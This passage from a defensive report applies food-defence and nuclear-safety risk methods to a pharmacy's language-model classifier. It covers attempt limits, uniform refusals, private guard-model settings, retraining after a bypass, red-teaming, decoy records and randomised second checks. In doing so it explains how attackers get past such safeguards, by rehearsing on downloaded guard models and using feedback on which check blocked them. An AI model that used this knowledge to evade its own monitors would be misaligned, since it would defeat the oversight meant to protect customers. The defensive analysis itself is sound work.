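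### Allowing fewer tries and giving less feedback

The pharmacy can make a good classifier much harder to beat by limiting how often one person can try. Suppose it sends an account to a pharmacist after three flagged messages, and the classifier flags every failed attack. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per try would need about 230 accounts for an even chance of succeeding once, while one with a 2% chance would need about 12. Limits on tries work best alongside a low miss rate, and only if new accounts are hard to create. The pharmacy could require a verified prescription before an account can ask about controlled medicines.

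Few harmless customers would reach the limit by chance. If the classifier flags 0.05% of harmless messages independently, someone who sends 20 messages a year has about a one in seven million chance of being flagged three times. The real risk is much higher because worried customers rephrase blocked questions, so the third flag should bring in a pharmacist rather than suspend the account.

An attacker may spread attempts across many accounts, so the software should also look for groups of accounts that share a device, a delivery address or unusual wording. A family may share a device and an address, so a match is again only a reason for a person to review the accounts.

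Feedback to the attacker can undo much of the benefit of using several checks. Suppose three independent checks each pass one try in ten. An attacker who learns only that a request failed needs about 1,000 tries on average to get past all three. If the service reveals which check stopped the request, and the attacker can keep what already works, about 30 tries may be enough. Real checks are harder to beat one at a time, but the pharmacy should still give the same refusal after the same delay, whichever check raised the flag. Staff can read the reason in the log. Customers won't see that reason, which could have been useful to them, so the refusal should offer help from a pharmacist.

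Neither measure limits how much an attacker can rehearse elsewhere. If the pharmacy uses a guard model that anyone can download, an attacker can test requests on a private copy without leaving a trace in the pharmacy's logs. The pharmacy can make that copy a poorer guide to its own system by keeping its policy text, thresholds and additional training private. For the same reason, BSI recommends that a TACCP team record its controls confidentially. Such confidentiality conflicts with Red Hat's proposal for public hazard logs. The pharmacy could publish the hazard and the date of the fix but withhold details that would help someone repeat the attack.

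### Responding to a find and reassessing the plan

Once someone has found a way past the classifier, the harm depends on how quickly the pharmacy blocks it. If people use the method 40 times a day, a fix that takes three weeks allows 840 uses, while one that takes two days allows 80. The pharmacy can restrict the affected topic immediately and send those questions to a pharmacist while engineers retrain the classifier.

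Training the classifier on the one known wording of an attack might stop only that wording. Engineers should also train it on variations and on harmless messages in the same style, as Karne did, and keep some of the variations for testing. They should then search the logs for earlier uses of the attack.

The pharmacy will find some weaknesses only if it looks for them. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular red-teaming by people, because a classifier developed using only synthetic tests may fit those tests too closely. They also advise testing the whole service, including the software around the classifier.

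Part 121 requires a company to reanalyse its whole plan at least every three years. It must also reanalyse the plan, or the affected part, when something significant changes, when new information about a vulnerability appears, or when staff have not carried out a control properly. The 2017 edition of PAS 96 recommends a review every year and after any alert. Guard models change quickly, so even a year seems long for the pharmacy. It could reassess every three months, and whenever a supplier updates a model or someone publishes an attack on a similar system. The eCFR text also requires companies to finish a reanalysis before a change takes effect, which for the pharmacy would mean before customers can use a new tool.

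### Managing risk without probabilities

Conventional risk analysis multiplies how often each bad event happens by how much harm it does, then adds the results:

R = sum of f_i·c_i

Here f_i is the yearly frequency of event i and c_i is its consequence. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* argues that this is impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the events or estimate their frequencies, particularly when attackers adapt. The frequencies also depend on the defences. If the pharmacy strengthens its website, attackers may move to a staff tool, which would make the old frequency estimates for both useless.

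The paper proposes more than 100 strategies that don't need these estimates, in five groups: robust design, detection and response, systematic methods for finding risks, measures against adaptive adversaries, and long-term planning. Several match the measures above. For example, studying an adversary's past moves to adapt faster supports quick retraining. Others are new to the pharmacy's plan. The pharmacy could create a decoy customer record that no honest request would open, so that any attempt to read it raises an alarm. It could also randomly vary which low-scoring conversations get a second check, so that an attacker can't learn which ones will escape it.

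The catalogue is more useful for finding ideas than for choosing between them, because the evidence for it is limited. In an earlier study of a system that sometimes invented facts, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. That study did not consider attackers, and the paper reports no security test of its own. It mentions that game theory can guarantee security even against well-resourced adversaries, but such a guarantee would hold only if the model of the attacker's options were complete.

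The pharmacy may be unable to estimate how often someone will attack, but it can still measure how many tries a given attack takes, how many tries an account allows and how long a fix takes.

The paper also warns that overlapping safeguards can create new kinds of failure, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The pharmacy's limit of three flags could cause such a failure. A customer who has taken too many tablets might rephrase an urgent question three times and end up waiting for a pharmacist who is not on duty. The handover screen therefore has to show the pharmacy's fixed emergency message at once.
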